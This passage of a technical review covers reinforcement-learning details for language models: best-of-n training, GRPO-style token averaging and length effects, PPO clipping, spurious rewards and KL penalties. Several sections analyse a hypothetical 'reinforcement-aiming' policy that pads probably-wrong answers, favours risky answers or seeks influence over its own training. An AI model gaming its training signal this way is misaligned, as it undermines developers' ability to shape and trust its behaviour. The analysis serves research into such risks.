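Some methods, including *RSPO* ("risk-seeking policy optimization", 2025), directly optimize the best score in a group. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits an answer with its expected improvement over the best of the other samples. Against seven safe answers, a risky answer earns 0.09 and another safe one earns zero. Against seven risky answers, a safe one earns 0.058 and another risky one earns 0.025, so the credit preserves a mixture of safe and risky answers. *An Energy-Based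 Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) likewise explains that a policy trained for use with best-of-n learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones.

Drawing many answers for every request takes a lot of compute, though, and the system must finish them all before it can choose one. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) rules this out for live voice conversations and instead uses best-of-n distillation, which trains the model to produce the kind of answer that would have been chosen.

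BOND gives two ways to train a model to match best-of-n sampling. The simpler one trains the model to imitate the winning answers. The other uses a policy gradient with log F as the reward, where F now includes ties, and a KL penalty of strength 1/(n − 1). When each answer has a fixed score, both methods have essentially the same ideal policy. But in a test on news summaries with n = 8, imitation alone raised the rank of the model's answers more slowly than the policy gradient or a combination of the two.

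With random scores, imitation and the policy gradient can shift the share of risky answers in opposite directions. Starting from equal shares of safe and risky answers, imitation raises the risky share to 73%. But the average of log F is −0.73 for a risky answer and −0.16 for a safe one, so the policy gradient pushes the risky share toward about 2%. The logarithm penalizes a very low rank far more than it rewards a high one, and Sessa and colleagues note that it mainly teaches a model to avoid bad answers. Ranking therefore favours variance when training imitates the winning answers, but not in every method that uses ranks.

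### Passing, winning and scoring well

When answers are reinforced only if they score above a threshold, a policy that aims for reinforcement has no reason to improve an answer that is sure to pass, while a policy that aims for reward would still try to raise its score, for example from 0.6 to 1. If the safe answer falls short of the threshold, the policy that aims for reinforcement would choose a riskier answer that might pass, even when this lowers its expected reward.

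Under best-of-n with imitation, an answer's expected update weight is its chance of winning. In the example, the risky answer is more likely to win than the safe one, whatever the other seven samples are. Even against seven risky answers, a risky answer wins 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a safe one. A reinforcement-aiming policy would therefore always choose the risky answer, whereas a reward-aiming policy would always choose the safe one. The reinforcement-aiming policy might also prefer answers whose scores from a noisy judge vary widely, even if their average score is lower.

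Imitation can also produce the same risk-taking in a policy that aims at neither, because the policy learns whatever habits the selected samples show. When those samples come from another model, as in *Marathoner*, the trained model can also learn that model's risky habits.

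## Averaging over tokens or over answers and the effect of length

Advantages and filters give each answer a single number, but an update changes the probabilities of individual tokens. In GRPO, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. The software then averages the terms for all the tokens into one update, and the averaging method determines how much a long answer counts.

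### Three ways to average

Let A be an answer's advantage, T its length in tokens, G the number of answers in the group, and g the gradient of one token's log-probability. Leaving out clipping, the three common rules are

GRPO: (1/G) · Σ over answers of [ (1/T) · Σ over tokens of A · g ]

DAPO: (1/total tokens) · Σ over answers of [ Σ over tokens of A · g ]

Dr. GRPO: (1/(G · C)) · Σ over answers of [ Σ over tokens of A · g ]

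The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers. DAPO averages over all the tokens at once. Dr. GRPO divides the sum over tokens by a constant, C, such as the maximum length the trainer allows.

Suppose a group contains two correct answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. The advantages are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and C is 1,000. The table gives the weight on each token, in thousandths. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which the table does not reflect.

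| Answer | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +2.50 | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −2.50 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.25 |

GRPO's rule gives each token in the short answers ten times the weight of each token in the long ones. Training therefore strengthens the tokens of the short correct answer more than those of the long correct answer, and weakens the tokens of the long wrong answer less than those of the short wrong answer. DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight every token in the group equally, so the long answers contribute ten times as much to the total weight as the short ones. DAPO's divisor still depends on the lengths of the sampled answers, while Dr. GRPO's is constant.

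### What dividing by length does to the goal

The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the REINFORCE gradient is also a sum over tokens, with no division by length. Dr. GRPO's rule matches it up to a constant factor. For a fixed baseline b, GRPO's rule instead gives the average update

∇ Σ π(y) · (r(y) − b) / T(y)

The baseline no longer drops out, because b/T(y) differs from answer to answer. With b at 0.5, a correct answer counts as if its reward were 0.5/T, and a wrong answer as if its reward were −0.5/T. Correct answers still rank above wrong ones, but shorter answers rank higher among the correct ones and longer answers rank higher among the wrong ones.

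This division does not always change the length of answers. If an answer's length is unrelated to its success, the advantages average to zero at every length, so on average training pushes toward neither long nor short answers. The division matters when the policy can partly predict whether an answer will succeed. Suppose it makes a mistake 100 tokens in that guarantees failure. If it stops there, the decision to stop gets a weight of −0.5/100. If it writes 900 more tokens, the decision to continue gets a weight of −0.5/1,000. Training therefore discourages stopping more than continuing. When an answer is likely to succeed, the signs reverse and training favours stopping.

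Because the positive and negative advantages in a group always balance, a high share of wrong answers is not enough to make answers longer. The policy must also write differently when it fails. This qualifies the argument in *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) that hard training sets increase length because the model fails more often on them.

Dividing by length also affects the openings that answers share. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, put ten methods into one formula and examined the tokens that several answers have in common. With equal weights, an opening common to the whole group gets no net push, like any other trait that every sample shares. Dividing by length can give it one. If two answers share an opening and the correct one has 100 tokens while the wrong one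 has 1,000, each opening token gets 1/200 − 1/2,000 = +0.0045, or −0.0045 if the lengths are swapped. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the rule encourages shorter outputs, but their argument is theoretical and they did not measure lengths.

### Do wrong answers get longer?

Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH questions with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited that growth. Wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

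They found the same length division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula has no such term. Some of this code predates GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every training example has the same length.

In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 grade-school problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens over 100 steps of GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212. This is the expected pattern, but the sample is small and there was no run with a different averaging rule.

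Training on wrong answers seems to matter more generally. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a method that repeatedly samples answers and fine-tunes on them produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong answers than when it used only correct ones. The length division probably explains only part of the difference between the two kinds of training data. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones, Dr. GRPO's correction did not change the pattern of performance.

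### Token averaging helps some models and hurts others

*DAPO* argues for averaging over tokens because, under GRPO's rule, a model learns too little from good long answers and training penalizes gibberish and repetition in bad long ones too weakly. Switching to token averaging raised the 32-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy only from 41% to 42%, but the team kept it because training was more stable and answer length grew in a healthier way.

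In later tests, the better rule depended on the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Tricks or Traps?*, compared the two rules on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When training started from the pretrained version, the model learned faster and reached higher accuracy with token averaging, especially on hard problems. Averaging within each answer did better on most datasets when training started from the post-trained version. The researchers suggest that a model with stable reasoning does not need equal weight on every token.

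Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, offer a more specific explanation. Under token averaging, the total weight of the correct answers is proportional to their average length, and the same is true of the wrong answers. If wrong answers are much longer, they dominate the update. Averaging within each answer avoids this but shrinks the influence of long answers. Token averaging should therefore suit a model whose answers vary widely in length, as long as its right and wrong answers are about equally long on average.

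Their own rule averages over the tokens of all correct answers and, separately, over the tokens of all wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of answers in its set. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, with groups of sixteen answers. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks after 500 training steps.

| Model and training set | Within each answer | Over all tokens | Balanced |
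|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

They conclude that token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaging within answers suits Qwen3-1.7B. The lengths they measured fit their explanation, and the difference between the models matches the finding in *Tricks or Traps?*, since only the Qwen3 model had been through post-training. But most of the gaps between the two methods are about one percentage point. On DAPO-17k, the Qwen2.5 model finished slightly lower with token averaging, although its best score during training was slightly higher.

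Token averaging gives long answers extra weight, which they call a bias, but the exact gradient of average reward does the same. Their evidence better supports a claim about stability. The balanced rule also keeps part of GRPO's length-dependent weighting. If a group has one correct answer of 100 tokens and one wrong answer of 1,000, the rule gives the same weights as GRPO.

### Whole-answer methods and their corrections

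Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced GSPO to stabilize the training of very large models, particularly mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. GSPO compares the whole answer's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that wrote it, and takes the T-th root:

s = (π(y) / π_old(y))^(1/T)

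The root keeps the ratio on the same scale for answers of any length. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the answer's probability rises by a factor of 2.7, but s is only 1.001. The root also reintroduces division by length, because the derivative of log s is 1/T times the sum of the token gradients. *HISPO* (2026) gives the resulting GSPO gradient, which multiplies each answer's average token gradient by s · A. Before the first update on a batch, s is 1 and the gradient is identical to GRPO's.

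Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about images and found that its answers grew longer under GRPO but steadily shorter under GSPO. They attribute the shortening to GSPO's clipping, which removed more wrong answers than correct ones from the update, so that the remaining correct answers pushed the model toward brevity. When they added a set of harder mathematics problems to the training data, answers grew longer under GSPO too.

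Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by its length, which cancels the division.

| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | AIME 2024 accuracy, GSPO | AIME 2024 accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 76.7% | 83.6% |

The gain comes with answers that are 50% to 60% longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues treat the added length as a sign of greater ability, but the experiment does not show whether the extra tokens are necessary or whether a smaller correction would have produced the same gain.

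*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a vision model to list the objects in crowded images, switched from dividing by length to Dr. GRPO's constant divisor. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages, so dividing by length pushed the model to list fewer objects.

Another remedy changes the samples and keeps the averaging rule. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for groups in which every answer is correct and truncate any answer more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average. The truncated answer usually loses its conclusion and fails the check, so it gets a negative advantage. They used groups of 32. The rule would never apply in a group of eight, because no value in a group that small can lie more than 2.65 standard deviations above the mean.

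When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, its average AIME 2024 answer shrank from 15,498 to 3,342 tokens and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. The limit must account for some of the shortening. The same recipe lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.4% to 65.3%, but doubling the limit avoided the loss. Cutting only about 0.5% of answers also made the policy's outputs less varied, and Wu and colleagues added a penalty to counter this.

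### Brief when confident, lengthy when failing

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on length, so a policy that aims at reward writes more only if this improves its chance of success. Under GRPO's rule, length also affects reinforcement directly. The expected weight on each token is proportional to (q − b)/T, where q is the policy's chance of success, b is the baseline and T is the answer's length in tokens. A policy that aims at reinforcement should therefore keep its answers short when q is above b and long when q is below it.

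Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the policy can stop after 100 tokens or continue to 1,000. The table gives each token's expected weight in thousandths, without the factor 1/G.

| Success if it stops | Success if it continues | Weight if it stops | Weight if it continues | Reward-aiming policy | Reinforcement-aiming policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | +4.0 | +0.4 | Indifferent | Stops |
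| 80% | 90% | +3.0 | +0.4 | Continues | Stops |
| 10% | 10% | −4.0 | −0.4 | Indifferent | Continues |
| 20% | 10% | −3.0 | −0.4 | Stops | Continues |

The reinforcement-aiming policy loses ten percentage points of accuracy in the second row by skipping a useful check, and the same amount in the last row by padding an answer that is probably wrong. With a constant divisor, the expected weight is proportional to q − b at any length, so the two policies make the same choices. They also do so under DAPO's rule, apart from the small effect of an answer's own length on the total token count.

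These choices suit a policy whose goal is to strengthen one action within the answer, such as its decision to try a certain method. If the goal is to make the entire text more likely, the number of tokens also matters. When the tokens' gradients are unrelated and similar in size, the change in the answer's log-probability is proportional to the weight per token times the number of tokens. Length then cancels out under GRPO's rule. Under Dr. GRPO's rule, the log-probability of a 1,000-token correct answer increases ten times as much as that of a 100-token one, so a policy with this goal would pad answers it predicted would be correct.

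### Why answers grow without any such aim

All the observed changes in length can be explained without assuming that the policy reasons about averaging rules. When long reasoning solves more hard problems, the reward itself reinforces it. When a model that has gone wrong sometimes stops and sometimes rambles on, GRPO's averaging rule weakens stopping more than rambling, so the model learns to keep going. Answers can also get shorter. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO drove answers to questions about audio toward almost no reasoning, apparently because terse answers earned the reward just as well.

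Answers can lengthen even on problems that provide no reward signal. Wu and colleagues tracked problems that the model already solved in every sample, so all the advantages were zero. During GRPO training, answers to these problems still grew longer and used words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce another round of checking, more frequently. These words also became more frequent on hard problems, where they are useful, and the researchers conclude that the pattern spread from there through the shared parameters. A policy aiming for reinforcement would have had no reason to lengthen the answers to the problems it already solved.

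Developers could distinguish a deliberate aim from a habit by telling the model that training had switched to a constant divisor. If the model had been padding its failed answers to dilute the penalty, it would then stop, whereas a habit would persist until further updates removed it.

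## Clipping the probability ratio in PPO and GRPO

Training often involves several updates on one batch of answers. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that generated them. PPO and GRPO measure this difference with the probability ratio, ρ, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes a token's gradient once ρ has risen far enough above 1 if the token's advantage is positive, or fallen far enough below 1 if the advantage is negative.

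### The clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the following objective. In a language model, it applies to each token:

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint. With the usual ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The token's update weight is ρ · A when the unclipped term is smaller, but the gradient is zero when the clipped term is smaller, because the objective is then constant.

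| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Push up | Push up | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Push down | Push down |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the probability ratio is above the clipping range and the advantage is positive, or below the range and the advantage is negative. If updates on other tokens have lowered the ratio of a token with a positive advantage to 0.7, its gradient still raises its probability, which helps to reverse the drop. Clipping does not limit every large update. For example, a token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 3 still gets a weight of −3.

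Advantages of 2 and 0.2 both stop producing a gradient at a probability ratio of 1.2, but the ratio gets there in fewer updates with the larger advantage. The table shows the ratio after repeated updates on the same sample for a token that starts with a probability of 0.3, when only its logit is adjustable and the step size is 0.1.

| Updates | Advantage 0.2 | Advantage 2 | Advantage 2 without clipping |
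|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.46 |

The smaller advantage would need 19 updates to reach the clipping limit. After four updates, the larger advantage, which is ten times the size, has raised the probability only about five times as much.

On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with a clipping limit of 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without clipping it averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

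### When clipping does nothing, and what it leaves free

Clipping has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch, because every ratio is then 1, however large the advantages are. With only one update per batch, clipping therefore never has an effect, unless the ratio also reflects a mismatch between the copy of the model that writes the answers and the copy being trained. Lambert describes one to four updates per batch as common practice, while *DAPO* takes sixteen. Fontana and colleagues note that GRPO-style methods also converge with a single update per batch, and suggest that clipping may be unnecessary. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method without clipping.

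Clipping only switches off one token's gradient. Other samples can still move that token's probability, so clipping doesn't cap how much it can change, although people also describe it that way. In the example above, suppose the only alternative token has a probability of 0.7 and a negative advantage. When the good token reaches 0.36, its own gradient stops. The alternative is then at 0.64, a ratio of 0.91, so training keeps pushing it down until it reaches 0.56. By then the good token is at 0.44, a ratio of 1.47.

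The optimizer can also move a token's probability ratio past the clipping limit. Fontana and colleagues prove that Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps moving the parameters in the same direction after the gradient has vanished, because it averages recent gradients.

The limit also resets with each new batch. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten batches ends up 6.2 times as likely, so clipping mainly slows reinforcement rather than capping it.

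### Why rare tokens reach the limit first

With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 loses its upward gradient once its probability reaches 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, because that would take a probability of 1.08, and the same is true of any token that starts above about 0.83. Rare tokens also reach the limit faster, because raising a token's logit changes its log-probability in proportion to one minus its probability.

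*DAPO* reports that in its first GRPO runs, the answers in some groups quickly became almost identical. Tokens that hit the upper clipping limit had an average probability below 0.2, which suggested that clipping was limiting how much the probability of unlikely tokens could increase. *DAPO* therefore raised the upper clipping parameter to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, since raising the lower one could drive some tokens' probabilities to zero. The change made the policy's outputs more varied and raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 36% to 38%.

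The new limit allows a token with probability 0.01 to rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. After ten rounds at the limit, its probability would be about 0.12 instead of about 0.06.

On a hard prompt, a group may contain only one successful answer, which gets a large advantage. If that answer depended on an unlikely step, clipping may soon remove the step's gradient, while ordinary words in the same answer keep theirs.

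### Clipping whole answers, or only the weights

GSPO clips a length-adjusted ratio for the whole answer, so one unusual token has little effect on it. If one token in a 1,000-token answer triples in probability and the rest stay the same, GRPO's ratio for that token is 3, while GSPO's ratio for the answer is 1.001. Clipping in GSPO therefore needs a much narrower range to have any effect. When the ratio for an answer with a positive advantage exceeds the upper limit, all the answer's tokens lose their gradient.

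CISPO (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization) clips the ratio but keeps the gradient. Leaving out the averaging over tokens, its update weight is

clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A

With an upper limit of 0.2, CISPO gives a token with a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of 2 a weight of 2.4. A token with the same ratio and an advantage of 0.2 gets 0.24. PPO would give both tokens a weight of zero. CISPO therefore keeps reinforcing rare tokens, and a higher advantage always brings a larger weight.

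Like GSPO, CISPO came from an organization training large mixture-of-experts models, and Lambert expects both methods to help less in small academic experiments.

### Random rewards that improved a model

Surprising evidence about clipping comes from training with meaningless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt and eight updates per batch. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard math benchmark. The table shows the gain after 300 steps with different rewards.

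| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards still raised accuracy when only one answer in a thousand earned a reward, although every answer in about 98% of groups would then have received the same reward. On Llama and OLMo models, random rewards generally left accuracy flat or lowered it.

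The researchers traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code in its solution without being able to run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training, and was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Telling the untrained model to begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%, while the same instruction lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

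This explains why more code helped Qwen, but not why random rewards produced more code. The rewards had no connection to the answers, so without clipping the average push is zero. Shao, Li and colleagues show that clipping breaks this balance. Suppose advantages of +1 and −1 are equally likely:

- At a ratio of 1.3, the positive advantage produces no gradient and the negative one has a weight of −1.3, so the average is −0.65.
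- At a ratio of 0.7, the positive advantage has a weight of +0.7 and the negative one produces no gradient, so the average is +0.35.
- Inside the band, the two cancel.

Clipping thus pushes tokens back toward the band. A rare token can leave the band on either side, but a token with a probability of 0.85 can leave it only at the bottom, so clipping can only correct it upward. The researchers conjecture that this strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. In their runs, the average probability of sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it.

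They also prevented clipping by deleting it from the code, using larger minibatches, or collecting fewer answers per round. None of these methods gave a reliable improvement. But the runs without the clipping code were erratic, and some reached high accuracy by chance. The other two methods left only one update per batch, so those runs made an eighth as many updates. The comparison therefore supports the clipping explanation but doesn't settle it. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, while the 2026 revision attributes the gains to clipping.

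### Was clipping the cause?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with similar settings and reached the opposite conclusion. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping made the policy's outputs less varied, but accuracy could improve whether variety rose or fell.

They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. With random rewards, however, the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, so the much smaller correction could still matter if it kept the same direction over many updates. The improvement in unclipped runs is better evidence against the clipping explanation.

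Another possible cause is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao, Li and colleagues likewise found that the gains from spurious rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. Contamination is compatible with the clipping explanation, because it could explain what training brought out, but something else must have pushed the model toward it.

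Chen, Li and colleagues doubt that contamination alone explains the gains from random rewards, because those rewards also improved other models. Without clipping, a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before its gradients exploded. However, they describe that model's base and teacher models as contaminated too, so memorization may still have contributed.

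The paper's own explanation is that random rewards harm strong models less. If n of G answers are correct, the expected loss of advantage for the correct answers is n(G − n)/G. This equals the total advantage that accurate rewards would have given them, so on average random rewards don't favor correct answers, however strong the model is. The formula can help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

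Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat what the original model achieves with better prompting. Shao, Li and colleagues found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could substantially raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy.

*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Whatever the cause, the code habit grew under a reward that did not favour it, so a habit can spread during training without earning more reward.

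### Does clipping penalize a policy that chases very high returns?

Mallen of Redwood Research argues that clipping might favour a policy that seeks influence over one that seeks return. His argument has four steps:

1. Clipping prevents an action's probability from changing by more than about 20% in one round of training.
2. Beyond some point, a higher return therefore brings no more reinforcement.
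3. A policy that maximizes expected return will still make sacrifices for a chance at an extremely high return.
4. Training will therefore strengthen this policy less than one that aims directly at its future influence on behaviour.

Suppose a safe action always has an advantage of +1, while a gamble has an advantage of +10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise. The gamble's expected advantage is higher, at 1.2. Suppose also that enough small updates are made for every ratio to reach its clipping limit and stop there. The safe action always becomes 20% more likely. The gamble becomes 20% more likely a fifth of the time and 20% less likely the rest of the time, for an average change of −12%. A policy that aims for reinforcement would therefore choose the safe action, even though gambling would earn a higher return on average.

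The 20% cap is the weakest step in the argument. As shown above, the cap has no effect on the first update, so with a single update per batch the gamble would get more reinforcement than the safe action. Other samples can also move a token past the cap. Under CISPO, the weight keeps growing with the advantage. Even in ordinary GRPO training, Chen, Li and colleagues report that clipping usually affects less than 1% of tokens. Those few could still matter, because a rare token may be the one that starts an answer on an unusual plan.

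Once a token's probability ratio reaches its limit, a higher return no longer adds reinforcement, but the return at which this happens depends on the baseline, the token's probability, and the number and size of the updates. A token that starts at a probability of 0.95 never reaches the upper limit. Within one answer, an extremely high return may therefore add no extra reinforcement to the rare token that determines the plan, while still adding a little to the common tokens used to carry it out.

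Pursuing extreme returns also requires a reward with a wide range. When every correct answer scores 1, maximizing expected return means maximizing the chance of success. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which limits the advantage to 3.87 in a group of sixteen, so an advantage of 10 is impossible. The argument applies better to PPO with a value network and rewards that can occasionally be very large.

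Even where all this holds, it doesn't follow that training favours influence-seeking. Mallen himself considers it plausible that the policy would still maximize return, but only up to a bound, by maximizing the expected value of u(return), where u is an increasing function that levels off. If u limits each advantage to between −1 and +1, the safe action is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The policy then picks the safe action without taking its future influence into account. A fixed bound would not match the clipping limit for every token, but a rough match would be enough to avoid the worst gambles. Clipping is therefore a reason to expect training to favour policies that are indifferent to very high returns. Such policies need much less knowledge of the training process than policies that aim at influence.

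## KL penalties, entropy bonuses and the optimizer

Ratio clipping depends on how far a token's probability has moved since the policy generated the batch. A KL penalty depends on how far the policy has moved since reinforcement learning began, and an entropy bonus depends on how varied its outputs are. Neither the penalty nor the bonus depends on the checker's score, but either can make an update lower a token's probability when it would otherwise have raised it. The optimizer converts the gradient into a change in the parameters, and its rules also affect how much each sample influences that change.

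### The penalty and its optimum

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The reference model π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. With a penalty of strength β, training maximizes the average of each answer's total:

total = r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Suppose an answer has a reward of 1 and a log-ratio of 12, and β is 0.05. After the KL penalty, its total is 1 − 0.05 × 12 = 0.4. If the group's mean total is 0.6, the advantage is −0.2, so training lowers the probability of an answer with a perfect score. A log-ratio of 12 means the answer is about 163,000 times as likely as under the reference model. In a 1,000-token answer, a 1.2% rise in each token's probability is enough to produce that ratio.

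The best policy under this objective is the one that DPO starts from, π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute the reward that this formula implies, r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, into the total. The reference model cancels, and the average total becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

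The three-answer example in the first section had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0.25. If that policy is the reference and β is 0.5, the optimal probabilities are about 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08. At those probabilities, the reward minus the KL penalty is about 0.68 for every answer, so every advantage is zero on average. The rewards no longer produce any reinforcement, even though the largest is still four times the smallest.

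When correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is about 485 million when β is 0.05. This penalty hardly limits accuracy, but it does preserve the proportions among correct answers. If the reference model solves a problem by algebra three times as often as by geometry, so does the optimal policy. If either method's share of correct answers rises above its share in the reference model, training weakens that method.

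### In the reward or in the loss

A trainer can subtract the penalty from the reward, as above, or add it to the loss as a separate term. Lambert describes three common arrangements. Leave-one-out methods sum the log-ratios over the whole answer and subtract the total from the answer's reward, so every token gets the same penalized reward. PPO subtracts each token's penalty from that token's reward. GRPO leaves the reward unchanged and adds a penalty for each token to the loss.

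The choice can determine whether training strengthens or weakens the answer with a total of 0.4. Suppose the group's mean reward before the penalty is 0.75. Under GRPO's arrangement, the answer's advantage is +0.25 (before dividing by the spread). The loss term gives each token an extra weight, which *iGRPO* (2026) derives as β · (π_ref/π − 1). For tokens that have become 1.2% more likely, this weight is about −0.0006, so training still strengthens the answer.

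Where the KL penalty is placed also matters when every answer in a group is correct. *ExTra* (2026) proves that if the penalty is in the loss, only the penalty acts on the policy in this case. If the penalty is in the reward, four correct answers with log-ratios of 2, 2, 2 and 4 have total rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Normalizing these within the group gives advantages of +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last, so the answer with the largest log-ratio gets the same advantage as a single wrong answer would.

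### Estimators that push the wrong way

There are too many possible answers to compute the KL divergence exactly, so the software estimates it from the sampled tokens. One estimator, K1, is the log-ratio of the current and reference probabilities. Another, K3, is s − 1 − log s, where s is the reference probability divided by the current one. K3 is never negative and is usually less noisy. Both estimators are correct on average, but training uses their gradients, which can be wrong.

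In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the four combinations of estimator and placement by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. The middle columns below follow from the formulas and show the penalty's weight on a sampled token, in multiples of β.

| Estimator and placement | Token at twice its reference probability | Token at half its reference probability | Training |
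|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −0.69 | +0.69 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | −1 | −1 | Unstable at some strengths |
| K3 in the reward | −0.19 | −0.31 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | −0.5 | +1 | Stable |

K1 in the reward moves both tokens' probabilities back toward the reference model and is the only combination with the correct average gradient. K1 in the loss gives every token the same weight, so its gradient averages to zero, as with any constant reward, and only adds noise. K3 in the reward most heavily penalizes the token that has already lost probability, so it can move the policy further from the reference model. GRPO puts K3 in the loss, which moves the policy in the right direction but in effect trains it to imitate the reference model's tokens, which is a different objective.

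Of the two stable versions, the one with K1 in the reward produced better models. With β at 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the advantage was 16% and 4%. In both versions, a smaller β gave higher accuracy on the training task.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects K3 in the loss by multiplying it by the token's probability ratio. On the first update from a batch, this ratio is 1, but its gradient isn't zero. Adding that gradient changes the token weights in the last row of the table to −0.69 and +0.69, the same as for K1 in the reward.

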